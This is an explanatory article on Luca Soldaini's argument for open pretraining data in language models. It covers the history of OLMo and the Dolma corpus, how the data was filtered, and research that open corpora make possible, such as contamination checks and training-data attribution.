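# Luca Soldaini's case for open pretraining data in language models

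## Who is Luca Soldaini, and what is open pretraining data?

Luca Soldaini is a computer scientist who works on the text that language models learn from. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, they co-led the data work for OLMo, a family of language models that Ai2 publishes with the data and code used to build them. They are the first author of the paper on Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens that Ai2 built to train OLMo. In papers, talks and interviews, Soldaini has argued that researchers cannot properly study a language model if its developer withholds the training data. Open pretraining data is training text that a model's developer has published for anyone to read, search or reuse.

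Soldaini came to language models from search. They earned a doctorate in computer science at Georgetown University in 2018, in the Information Retrieval Lab, where, according to their homepage, they worked with Nazli Goharian. Information retrieval is the study of how to find relevant documents in a large collection. They then worked at Amazon Alexa on open-domain question answering, in which a system must answer questions on any subject. According to the biography for *OLMo* (2024), their seminar at the University of Edinburgh, they joined Ai2 in 2022 and worked on the OLMo team and the team for Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for scientific papers. By mid-2025 they were a lead research scientist and co-led OLMo's data team with Kyle Lo. They moved to Microsoft in 2026.

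### Pretraining, tokens and post-training

A language model is a program that estimates which token comes next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. Anything the model learns about grammar or chemistry at this stage comes from the corpus.

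In *OLMo*, the paper on the first OLMo models, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe how they arranged the training data. They joined all the documents end to end, with a marker after each one, cut the result into pieces of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the pieces. Each training step used about four million tokens, so a pass over two trillion tokens takes nearly half a million steps. Because Ai2 released the data and the shuffling order, an outsider can work out exactly which text the model was trained on at each step.

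Token counts depend on the tokenizer. The same Dolma text comes to 3,059 billion tokens with the tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA and 2,668 billion with that of GPT-NeoX, an older open model. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer produces 2.45 tokens per word on Dolma's code, compared with 1.15 to 1.28 on everything else, because tabs and line breaks in code become separate tokens.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does little else. One current example is Prelude 9B, a European model from December 2026. The consortium behind it, OpenEuroLLM, warns in its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, that the model has no conversational ability and never refuses a request. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. For the first OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues trained the pretrained model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on preference data, which mark one response as better than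 another. Developers now often add a stage that rewards the model for correct or useful results. Post-training uses its own data, so a developer can publish the pretraining data and withhold the post-training data, or the reverse.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers differ widely in how much of a model and its training they let outsiders see. With closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, users send text to the company's servers and get text back. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Researchers can run it on their own machines, examine its internal computations and train it further, but they don't get a list of the documents it was trained on. Developers of fully open models release the training data too. In *OLMo & Friends*, a keynote at a 2025 workshop on open science, Soldaini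 listed training data, code and intermediate checkpoints among the components that Ai2 releases for OLMo. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved partway through training, which researchers can compare to follow how an ability develops.

The borders are blurry in practice. Groeneveld and colleagues list examples from 2022 to early 2024. Mistral released Mixtral's parameters with a brief report. MosaicML described the make-up of the dataset behind its MPT model but didn't release it, and the makers of Falcon released part of theirs. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, came with data, code and checkpoints. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training, describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as the main in-between case today in his Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all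 of it. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that come with data and code. Others use the phrase for any downloadable model, which is one reason "fully open" has caught on as a separate term.

When Soldaini took up the subject, developers disclosed little about their pretraining data. In an appendix, *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reviews what was known about the data behind six models, including the size of each corpus, its sources, and how the developer filtered it, removed duplicates and handled personal information. It reports that the public knew "next to nothing" about Claude's data. OpenAI gave no corpus size for GPT-4, but said the text came from the internet and third-party providers, was mostly in English and mostly predated September 2021. Google reported that PaLM 2's corpus was larger than its predecessor's and listed broad types of data, such as books and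 code.

LLaMA and Llama 2, both from Meta, are the most telling pair in the survey because Meta disclosed much less about the training data for the second, released only months later. For LLaMA, in February 2023, Meta gave a total of 1.4 trillion tokens and a breakdown by source: 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 15% from C4, an older cleaned web corpus, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and the rest from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A company named Together used this recipe to build an open imitation, RedPajama. Llama 2, released that July, was easier to obtain, but Meta gave only a total of two trillion tokens and said it had avoided its own users' data. It did not name the sources, which made the model harder to explain.

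The large open-weight developers have not reversed this since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with a data recipe. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for this recipe, which is less demanding than asking for the data itself.

A smaller group does publish the data:

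- Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 (the spelling changed along the way), and Ai2's *Olmo 3* advertises full traceability from the model back to its training data. On November 30, 2026 it added Olmicro, five small models for research with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, describes as fully open.
- Lambert's current list of developers that release data and code also has EleutherAI for Pythia, Hugging Face for SmolLM, and the Marin project.
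- In Switzerland a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the parameters, data and code.
- OpenEuroLLM, which the European Union co-funds, trained Prelude 9B on about ten trillion tokens in 35 languages. It has published the data for the main phase of pretraining and was still preparing the data for the final phase when it announced the model. One ingredient is Olmo-mix, a corpus that Ai2 assembled for a later OLMo.

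None of these organizations makes the strongest models, closed or open-weight. In late 2026, the groups that release all their pretraining data are still mostly nonprofits and publicly funded projects, and their models are modest in size.

### How OLMo began

On Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter and podcast, Soldaini, Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, who led OLMo's pretraining, told Lambert how the project began. In the autumn of 2022, Ai2 proposed working with the chipmaker AMD to train BLOOM on 300 billion more tokens. AMD did not answer until a month or two after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it said it wanted to start. By then, training BLOOM further no longer looked interesting, so the researchers needed a new plan.

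They date the start of OLMo to February 2, 2023, when perhaps 40 or 50 people at Ai2 spent half a day discussing what a language model project there might look like. Most of them had already committed to other work for the year and took this on as a side project. Meta released LLaMA that same month, which settled some of the open questions. The team chose seven billion parameters for its first large model because that was the smallest LLaMA size.

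The Ai2 team would gladly have skipped building a dataset, but no open corpus at the time was large enough for the training run they planned, which needed about two trillion tokens. C4 had 175 billion tokens and the Pile, EleutherAI's corpus, had 387 billion. RedPajama, with about 1.2 trillion, came out while the team was already at work. So did Falcon's corpus, but its makers released only a portion, which was also too small. The team therefore tried to reconstruct what other developers seemed to be using, guided by the LLaMA paper and by DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, which had the fullest documentation they could find. They collected the web pages at the end of March 2023 and gave the training team a first version of Dolma at the end of June. The initial grant of computing time was two million GPU hours on LUMI, a European supercomputer with AMD chips, and the first complete run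 of the seven-billion-parameter model took 35 days. Ai2 released OLMo in February 2024.

The shortage had ended by the time the Dolma paper appeared. A second RedPajama dataset offered 30 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Dolma, but Soldaini and colleagues wrote that it contained only web pages and that its makers had cleaned it only lightly, leaving most of the filtering to its users.

### What Dolma contains

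Dolma stands for "Data for Open Language Models' Appetite". The paper has 36 authors, so its claims are not Soldaini's alone, but its list of contributions is unusually specific about who did what. Lo and Soldaini led the project and took part in every aspect of it, including the talks with lawyers. Soldaini also developed the language filter and worked on the filters for text quality and personal information. Dolma includes, unchanged, the pair's earlier cleaned collection of about 40 million open-access papers from Semantic Scholar.

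Soldaini and colleagues give these figures for version 1.6, with tokens counted by LLaMA's tokenizer:

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Size (GB) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 9,812 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | code | 210 | 1,043 | 411 |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 339 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 38.8 | 268 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | public-domain books | 0.056 | 20.4 | 6.0 |
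| Wikipedia, Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 6.2 | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 11,519 | 3,059 |

Web pages make up 81% of the tokens, while Wikipedia supplies about one token in 700. The average web page has fewer than 700 tokens, and the 56,000 books average more than 100,000 each. Nearly all of the text is in English. The team chose English because the filtering methods that other developers had described were mostly for English. The team concedes that this choice reinforces the treatment of English as the default language.

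The team reduced roughly 200 terabytes to these 11, and most of the loss happened early in the processing of the web pages. They ran 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, 175.1 terabytes in all, through CCNet, an existing program for cleaning web text. CCNet estimates the language of each page, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.5 for English, which alone removed 61.7% of the data. CCNet also deletes paragraphs that recur across many pages, mainly headers and navigation menus. After CCNet had run, 27.7 terabytes were left.

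The team then looked for copies. Of the remaining documents, 53.2% shared a web address with another document, usually because Common Crawl had visited the page more than once. Of what was left after that step, 14.9% were exact duplicates or empty. The team next applied rules for quality, such as one that drops paragraphs without closing punctuation, and classifiers that score each sentence for hateful or obscene language. Finally, it removed repeated paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by one author. "Quality" is the usual word for the middle step, but the team objects to it in a footnote because it considers the criteria in such filters "inherently ideological".

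### What counts as open

These decisions matter for the Dolma paper's definition of openness, which includes both "sharing the data itself" and "documenting the process to curate it". Meta documented much of LLaMA's corpus but released none of it, so outsiders could imitate the corpus but could not search it. If a corpus is released without documentation, readers can search the text that was kept but cannot tell what the filters removed. Dolma's filters removed around 94% of the raw text. Ai2 therefore published its processing tools along with the corpus, so that others can rerun or change the steps.

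The definition also changed what went into Dolma. The team wanted to follow other developers' practice as closely as possible, but releasing a corpus publicly raises problems that developers can hide by keeping theirs private. The team left out Books3, a collection of books that was part of LLaMA's training data and is at the center of copyright lawsuits. They also masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, or dropped documents that contained many of them, a step that earlier developers rarely discussed. Dolma therefore approximates a commercial pretraining corpus, with known omissions. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that many models are trained on text that Ai2 could not have acquired or redistributed. Outsiders cannot measure how much Dolma differs from the corpora of developers that publish nothing about their data.

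## What is the argument, and how did it change from 2023 to 2025?

The fullest statement of the argument is in the jointly written introduction to the Dolma paper. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. What a language model does well or badly depends in part on its pretraining corpus.
2. The developers of the most capable models withhold that corpus or describe it only vaguely. Some do so even when they let anyone download the model.
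3. Outsiders therefore cannot test explanations that refer to the corpus. Suppose a model passes a chemistry exam. It may have learned chemistry, or the exam may have been in its training data, and its answers alone will rarely settle which.
4. Developers should therefore release their pretraining data and document how they made it.

To support the first step, Soldaini and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did better on tasks that resembled their pretraining data. They also cite work on social biases in the data, which may call for extra care from the model's users. Their survey of what developers disclose supports the second step.

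Publishing Dolma does not show what is in GPT-4's corpus, and anyone who wants to explain GPT-4's behavior needs OpenAI's data, which Ai2 cannot supply. The Dolma team therefore built Dolma to resemble other developers' corpora closely enough that researchers could use it to study current models, "even those developed behind closed doors". They gave much the same reason for keeping to English, which they expected would help findings on Dolma generalize to existing models. The argument therefore needs a premise missing from the four steps, that what researchers learn from a model trained on Dolma also holds for models trained on similar text that outsiders cannot read. This is plausible where both corpora consist mostly of Common Crawl pages, but much less certain where a developer has bought or generated text that Ai2 has never had.

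### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument for open data can be that it makes research easier, or that some research is impossible without it. Soldaini and colleagues make both claims in the Dolma paper. In the abstract, they describe research on language models as "challenging" when developers withhold their data. In the introduction, they go further and call open pretraining data "necessary to analyze how its composition influences model behavior".

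The weak claim also became broader between drafts. In an early version of the abstract, from the start of 2024, Soldaini and colleagues wrote that secrecy made "certain threads of language modeling research" challenging. In the later version, they extended this claim to scientific research on language modeling in general. They used the same example in both versions, understanding how training data affects what models can and cannot do, and added no support for the broader claim.

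The strong claim is close to true by definition. To relate a corpus to a model's behavior, a researcher needs to know something about both, and with a closed corpus half of the relation is missing. It is harder to defend for everything on the list of research that follows it. The list has five entries:

- memorization, a model's storing of passages from its training data so that it can reproduce them;
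- deduplication, the removal of repeated text;
- adversarial attacks, for example by someone who plants text in the training data;
- benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can inflate scores;
- training data attribution, which covers methods for estimating which training examples led to a given output.

Two of the works that the Dolma team cite for this list were done without public training data. Under memorization, they cite a 2023 study by Chang and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to fill in names removed from passages of novels. When the model gets such names right far more often than a reader could guess them, it has probably seen the book. The study thus found evidence about memorization in a closed model, although only OpenAI could confirm it against the corpus. Under attribution, the team cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues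 that did need the training data. The researchers worked at Anthropic on the company's own models and had access to data that outsiders did not.

This research requires access to the pretraining data, but "necessary" is too strong a word for publishing it, since people inside the company can do the research without publication. Publication lets outsiders do the research too and check what insiders report, which matters a good deal in a field that depends on replication.

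Soldaini's most emphatic wording in their own voice is about open models rather than open data. In a December 2024 talk in Vancouver, held alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS and published by the podcast Latent Space as *2024 in Open Models* (2024), they said that a large swath of research "could not happen at all if you didn't have open models". Their examples were research on modeling, model behavior, evaluation, inference and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Much of that research needs only a model with open weights, so the quote supports a different argument from the one for open data.

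### From the corpus to the whole pipeline

When Ai2 first released Dolma in August 2023, its stated purpose was practical. In the accompanying data sheet, a questionnaire that a dataset's makers answer about it, Soldaini and colleagues wrote that Dolma's "primary purpose" was to train OLMo. They added that people could also use it to train their own models or to study how a corpus and the models trained on it interact, for example by tracing a model's outputs back to the corpus. Dolma already had much of the information needed for such tracing, because it recorded the address of each web page, the Semantic Scholar number of each scientific paper and the repository name for each piece of code.

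The data sheet contains no complaint about other developers' secrecy, perhaps partly because the questionnaire covers only the dataset. The title already described Dolma as a corpus for "pretraining research", but the data sheet treats the study of models as secondary, something people might also do with the data.

Ai2 first released Dolma under its own ImpACT license, which was more restrictive than the word "open" suggests. Ai2 rated Dolma a medium-risk artifact under this license, so users could not redistribute the corpus unchanged. They could make and share derivatives, but they had to bind later users to the same restrictions and publish a report on the derivative's impact. Ai2 later switched to ODC-BY, a standard database license that mainly requires attribution. *Making a switch*, Ai2's announcement of the change, lists uses of Dolma that the institute had not expected, such as trying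 to predict which data closed models might have been trained on and experimenting with more efficient ways of training.

The 2024 paper reversed the order and put research first. Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for openness. One is that developers and users of applications can make better-informed decisions if they know what a model was trained on. For example, a company that wants a model for medical questions could check how much medical text the corpus contains. The other is that open data makes it possible to analyze how training data shapes a model's behavior, partly so that people who train models can question and improve their own data practices.

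In July 2024 Soldaini made the case at the Edinburgh seminar mentioned earlier. In the abstract, Soldaini complains that fewer and fewer developers disclose how they make their models, and asks which corpora they use, how they train and how much energy they consume. A published corpus would answer only the first question. By then the complaint was about disclosure in general, with data as only one part of it, and the announced topics also included the ethical and legal sides of OLMo.

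In the Vancouver talk that December, Soldaini added reuse as a reason for open data, telling the audience that a fully open release gives other people the whole recipe, from which they can take whatever they want. One group had used Ai2's pretraining data for an open replication of BitNet, a design for models with very low-precision parameters. Ai2 also reused other people's work. It took a lot of the data for the first stage of OLMo 2's pretraining from DCLM, a dataset project run by people at several institutions, which saved it from starting over. This argument doesn't depend on anyone searching Dolma to find out why a model said something.

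In the same talk, Soldaini criticized the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's new definition of open source AI, which calls for a data recipe "sufficiently detailed" for a reader to build an "equivalent" system. As Latent Space recorded it, Soldaini found both terms fuzzy and said, "Don't like that." They added that following the description might cost a reader, for example, ten million dollars. They conceded that open source licenses have never promised that software will be easy to get, so their complaint was about what good open source should be like rather than about consistency. They approved of the definition's ban on licenses that forbid particular uses, as Meta's Llama license does. Dolma's first license also restricted use and would have had difficulty meeting such a rule.

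The aims had widened again by the time of an Interconnects interview in January 2025. Software made the transcript, and Interconnects warns that it identifies the speakers poorly, so the attributions to Soldaini are less certain than those from a signed text. According to the transcript, Soldaini said that OLMo's role "keeps evolving". At first the team released every component so that everyone would have the tools to study language models, but now Soldaini also wanted Ai2 to work on abilities that companies overlook. Their example was Molmo, Ai2's model for images and text, which can point at things in a picture. They thought robotics would need this ability and said no other model of the kind had it.

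Later in the conversation Soldaini said, "We want to help more than just researchers," and added that Ai2 should not waste computing power on pretraining its own model if it could serve some use well by starting from another developer's. This is in tension with the case for open pretraining. Soldaini's test was whether pretraining still added something useful and generally interesting. They thought it did, and mentioned work on the last part of pretraining that would have been less clean on top of somebody else's model. But this reasoning treats open pretraining as a means to an end, and Soldaini expected to be able to plan only six months or perhaps a year ahead.

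The interview also includes an example of why researchers need to study more than one stage of training. Researchers had noticed certain patterns of speech in the first OLMo and wanted to know whether they came from pretraining or post-training. To find out, they needed the models from before and after post-training. Soldaini said it felt wrong to release a model without its post-trained version, because researchers could then study only half the problem. The same reasoning supports releasing post-training data, and it explains why the argument expanded from a corpus to everything else.

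By April 2025 that extension was explicit. For the keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Soldaini complained that the big labs say little about how they build their models, "even when the resulting models are openly distributed". The argument now covered several components, including training data, but its claim was no stronger. The claim was that opacity makes research on these models "challenging", the word from the Dolma abstract, and limits progress in the field.

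With Olmo 3 that November, anyone could use OlmoTrace, a feature that shows documents from the training data containing exact text matches with the model's answer. The 2023 data sheet had covered this use of the data in one sentence. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, tried OlmoTrace by asking the model for a conference biography. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a document about somebody else. The match shows where such wording occurs in the training data, but not where the model got its facts.

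Soldaini and Nathan Lambert discussed the release on The MAD Podcast episode *Open Source AI Strikes Back* (2025). The host's description includes national competition, a theme missing from the earlier texts. It covers Meta's retreat from open models, the Chinese labs that moved into the gap, and whether the United States can respond. These points can't be attributed to Soldaini in particular, because the description is the host's summary and the episode had two guests. In the chapter list, Dolma 3, the new corpus, has just over two minutes to itself near the start, while the chapters on post-training last almost 23 minutes.

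### Is accountability part of the argument?

Soldaini emphasizes transparency rather than holding AI companies to account, which is a common argument for open training data. Their homepage describes the aim of their research as "maximizing transparency" in how people create, train and evaluate language models, and they kept that sentence when they updated the page after Olmo 3. The word "accountability" does not appear in the introduction to the Dolma paper or in the abstracts of the Edinburgh and ICLR talks. The Dolma paper comes closest to the accountability argument where it states that secrecy affects the public as well as science, and expresses the hope that researchers will use the corpus to scrutinize closed models.

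Other people were making the accountability case at the time. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), published a month before Ai2 released Dolma, surveyed models billed as open source and found that many had inherited undocumented data "of dubious legality". It tied openness to "fairness and accountability at all points", beginning with data collection. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* starts from copyright. Companies and public interest groups have been saying less about their training data, commonly citing the threat of lawsuits, and the paper lists accountability among the things this harms.

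The two cases require different data. A scientist who wants to know how repeated text affects memorization can study Dolma and hope that the result carries over to other models. Dolma can't tell a novelist whether OpenAI trained on their book, because the answer depends on what OpenAI itself used. Soldaini's argument relies on an open imitation of closed corpora, so it fits the scientist's case. It helps the novelist only if companies accept its conclusion and publish their own data.

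Soldaini's views on regulation are consistent with this argument. In the Vancouver talk, speaking for themself and not for Ai2, they said the open-source community had "dodged a bullet" with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor had vetoed that autumn. They did not deny that AI has risks, but traced them to problems already familiar from the software industry and from software in sensitive fields such as medicine. They objected to lobbyists who present AI as an unknown alien technology. According to Latent Space, they wanted people who build and study open models to do more lobbying, which they called boring but necessary.

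## What can researchers learn from the data that the model alone does not show?

Researchers have used open corpora to find out whether a model's training data included its test questions, which passages the model memorized, whose writing it was trained on and where its behaviors come from. Their evidence varies in strength. Finding a text in the corpus shows that the model had the chance to learn from it, but not whether it did. A correlation between some property of the data and the model's behavior may have another cause. The strongest evidence comes from changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the results, but this is also the most expensive to get, since each comparison needs another training run.

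### Contamination and memorization

Finding a benchmark's text in the training data gives researchers good reason to doubt a model's score, because a test loses much of its value once its answers may have been in that data. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which Soldaini co-wrote, reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama. The analyses found leaked material from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, and from parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, were duplicates. Developers had already trained popular models on these corpora.

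*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search engine for exact phrases in 45.6 terabytes of text, made such checks cheaper. Its developers searched three major corpora and found contamination in 12 benchmarks. They also keep a bulletin on contamination in new web crawls, and people can submit benchmarks created after a corpus was released.

A developer can also look for test questions before training. Dolma's toolkit does this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set of texts. The filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. The program runs each test question through several hash functions, each of which turns a text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. It then runs each passage of the corpus through the same functions and flags the passage if all the bits at its positions are 1. If any of them is still 0, the passage can't be one of the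 test questions.

Some flagged passages match no test item, but other items happen to have set all their bits. Suppose a filter has ten bits per test item and seven hash functions. For n items, the filter has 10n bits, and the program sets a bit 7n times, sometimes repeating one. The chance that a given bit is still 0 at the end is about e^(−0.7), or 0.497, so roughly half the bits are 1. The program wrongly flags a passage only if all seven of its bits are 1, which has a chance of about 0.503^7, or 0.8%. At that rate, a program that checked each of Dolma's 4.4 billion documents once would wrongly flag about 36 million of them. With twenty bits per item and fourteen functions, the number drops to about 290,000.

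The filter catches every exact copy of a test item but almost no other version of it. If someone changes one word of a question, the hash functions map it to unrelated positions, so the filter misses paraphrases and translations. It also misses a question inside a longer passage, unless the program cuts the text at the same points. Exact phrase search finds questions inside longer passages, but it still misses paraphrases and translations.

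Even so, researchers who have the corpus can rule out exact copies, which they can't do from the model alone. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can track people's beliefs, including false ones. Its case study uses only OLMo 2, partly because the researchers could be certain that the test items were not in its training data. They also followed the model through pretraining and found that it beat chance on false beliefs after processing 12.5% of the data.

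Lee and colleagues (2022), whose *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* is on the Dolma team's list of research that needs open data, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. When they removed repeated text and trained new models, the models reproduced memorized text about ten times less often. Someone with only the finished model might see it reproduce a sentence, but could not count how often that sentence had occurred in training. The duplicates in RedPajama therefore waste computing time and can also increase memorization.

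### Can researchers infer the data from the model?

The main objection is that training leaves traces in a model, so a good enough test could detect contamination without the corpus. The study that asked GPT-4 for names missing from novels worked this way. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised a neater test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The questions in a published benchmark usually come in an arbitrary order, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it was almost certainly trained on the file. The test has a known rate of false alarms, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which companies often withhold. It also fails if the corpus contains the questions separately or in a different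 order.

Membership inference methods, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular document, have done much worse. Most rely on a model assigning higher probability to text it has already processed. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on the Pythia models and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. A large model typically processes each training document only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens, and much of the content of a document outside the training data also occurs in documents within it.

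Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a method that takes more computation. It compares the model with many others, some trained on the document and some not. It worked better, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Both groups needed open corpora to find this out. Duan and colleagues knew which documents Pythia had seen because EleutherAI had published the Pile, and Hayes and colleagues trained their models on C4. A positive result from a well-tested method is evidence about a closed model, and may be the only evidence if the company publishes nothing. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the document may have been in the corpus without leaving a detectable trace.

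### Whose writing do the filters remove?

Bias can enter a corpus when developers decide which pages to keep. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which Soldaini also co-authored, examined whose pages these decisions remove. The team found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page describing the site's creator and paired each description with another page from the same site. They used software to identify each creator's topic, occupation and country, then ran ten filters that developers had used on training data for language models, six that select for quality and four for English.

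One of the six is the set of rules that DeepMind wrote for Gopher, which removes pages that are too short or too repetitive, for example. The removal rates differed widely by topic and occupation, and less by region:

| Group | Lower removal rate | Higher removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | law, 19% | women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | counsellors, 16% | jewelry designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

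Part of the explanation is harmless. Lucy and colleagues found lists of products among the pages that scored low for English, and these had probably accompanied pictures. But they also found that some quality classifiers in effect select by topic. The English filters can drop English text from countries where people mainly speak other languages, because they treat each page as if it were in a single language.

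The results are directly relevant to Dolma, whose developers adopted all the Gopher rules. The study did not need a finished training corpus, however, because the raw pages were already public. The researchers needed an exact description of each filter, and they note that some developers describe their filters too vaguely for others to reproduce them. This supports the Dolma paper's inclusion of documentation in its definition of openness. The study counts pages but does not train a language model on the pages left after filtering, so it does not show whether such a model serves jewelry designers worse.

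To test their filters, the Dolma team ran data ablations in which they changed one decision about the data at a time, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 150 billion tokens, and compared its scores on eight test datasets with a baseline's. They tried two thresholds for the classifiers of hateful and obscene language, removing every sentence that scored above the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9% and generally led to models that scored better.

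Soldaini and colleagues kept the looser threshold anyway, because the stricter one would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. To their surprise, the filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates mostly removed different text, so each one reduced the total further. They planned to start from more web pages next time and filter more strictly.

This is good evidence about test scores but weak evidence about bias. The team cites earlier work in which methods for detecting toxic language discriminated against minority groups. A strict filter could raise the average score while deleting more of what those groups write. None of the eight datasets was designed to reveal this, but a count like the one in *AboutMe* might.

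Other ablations gave surprising results. Reddit posts and comments worked better as separate documents than joined into conversations. C4's rule about closing punctuation worked better alone than the full set of C4 rules. The team also trained the same small model on samples from six corpora, and the versions trained only on web pages fitted varied kinds of text worse than those trained on the Pile or Dolma. All these models were small and the team stopped their training early, so Soldaini and colleagues warn that some of the choices may not suit larger models. Anyone with enough computing power can use the released data and tools to check whether they do.

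### Where does a model's behavior come from?

In his Interconnects interview, Soldaini mentioned research on patterns of speech in the first OLMo but did not name it. The most likely candidate is *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), by Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, though nothing in the interview confirms this. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs with different words. Shaib and colleagues found 76% of the templates from model-written text in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those from human-written text, and post-training did not overwrite them. This suggests that the patterns come from pretraining, but the evidence is only a correlation because nobody removed the templates and retrained the model.

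Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), with Soldaini among them, built OLMoTrace, the tool that Willison tried. It finds exact matches in several steps:

1. From each position in the model's answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
2. It discards fragments and any run that lies inside a longer one, then keeps the runs made of the rarest tokens, since an unusual phrase is more informative than "on the other hand".
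3. It retrieves documents that contain each run and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole exchange.

An index prepared in advance lets the program search trillions of tokens in seconds.

The developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause. The model may have learned the phrase from many other documents, or assembled it from common words. It may also have learned a fact from a document that words it differently, and then the program finds no match. To know whether a document caused an answer, a researcher would have to know what the model would have written if it had not been trained on that document.

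Influence methods try to estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer, without retraining the model. Each document changes the model's parameters slightly during training. If that change would also make the answer more probable, the document gets a positive score. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied such a method to 2.5 billion pretraining tokens and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematical problems it usually did not, and the same documents tended to help with many problems of one type, apparently because they demonstrated a method. A search for text matching the answers would have missed this influence. The models belonged to the company Cohere, whose staff took part in the study and had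 access to the data.

Outsiders can do this kind of work on Olmo 3. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of text support a model's social reasoning, such as its ability to interpret people's intentions and emotions. They needed to confirm that the model had trained on the documents they scored, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

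The team sampled 5.68 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3 and sorted them into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so the team averaged them within each category, separately for four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests social reasoning, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of the social sciences and the other knowledge of science and technology.

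SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the categories had little in common with those of the other three benchmarks. Its correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.22, while theirs with one another were 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, text about everyday social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads helped most on SocialIQA. Technical documentation mattered more for the other three. Even the pattern for social science knowledge was closer to the one for scientific knowledge than to the one for social reasoning.

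To test whether the influential documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen text. They compared the damage from unlearning influential documents with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The difference was 0.2 points for science and technology and 0.17 for the social sciences, though the social sciences difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage.

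The influence scores therefore clearly passed a causal test on one benchmark out of four. Unlearning also only approximates removing the text and pretraining again. The whole study took about 37,000 GPU hours, whereas Groeneveld estimated on Interconnects that training a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on five trillion tokens took about 200,000. When Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on two other models with open data, unlearning again did selective damage, but the map of helpful categories differed for each corpus, so it may not apply to a closed model.

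Some behavior comes from post-training, and pretraining data alone won't explain it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the preference examples in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They looked for features more common in the preferred responses and predicted that training would strengthen them. Across the whole dataset, their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, compared with 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt.

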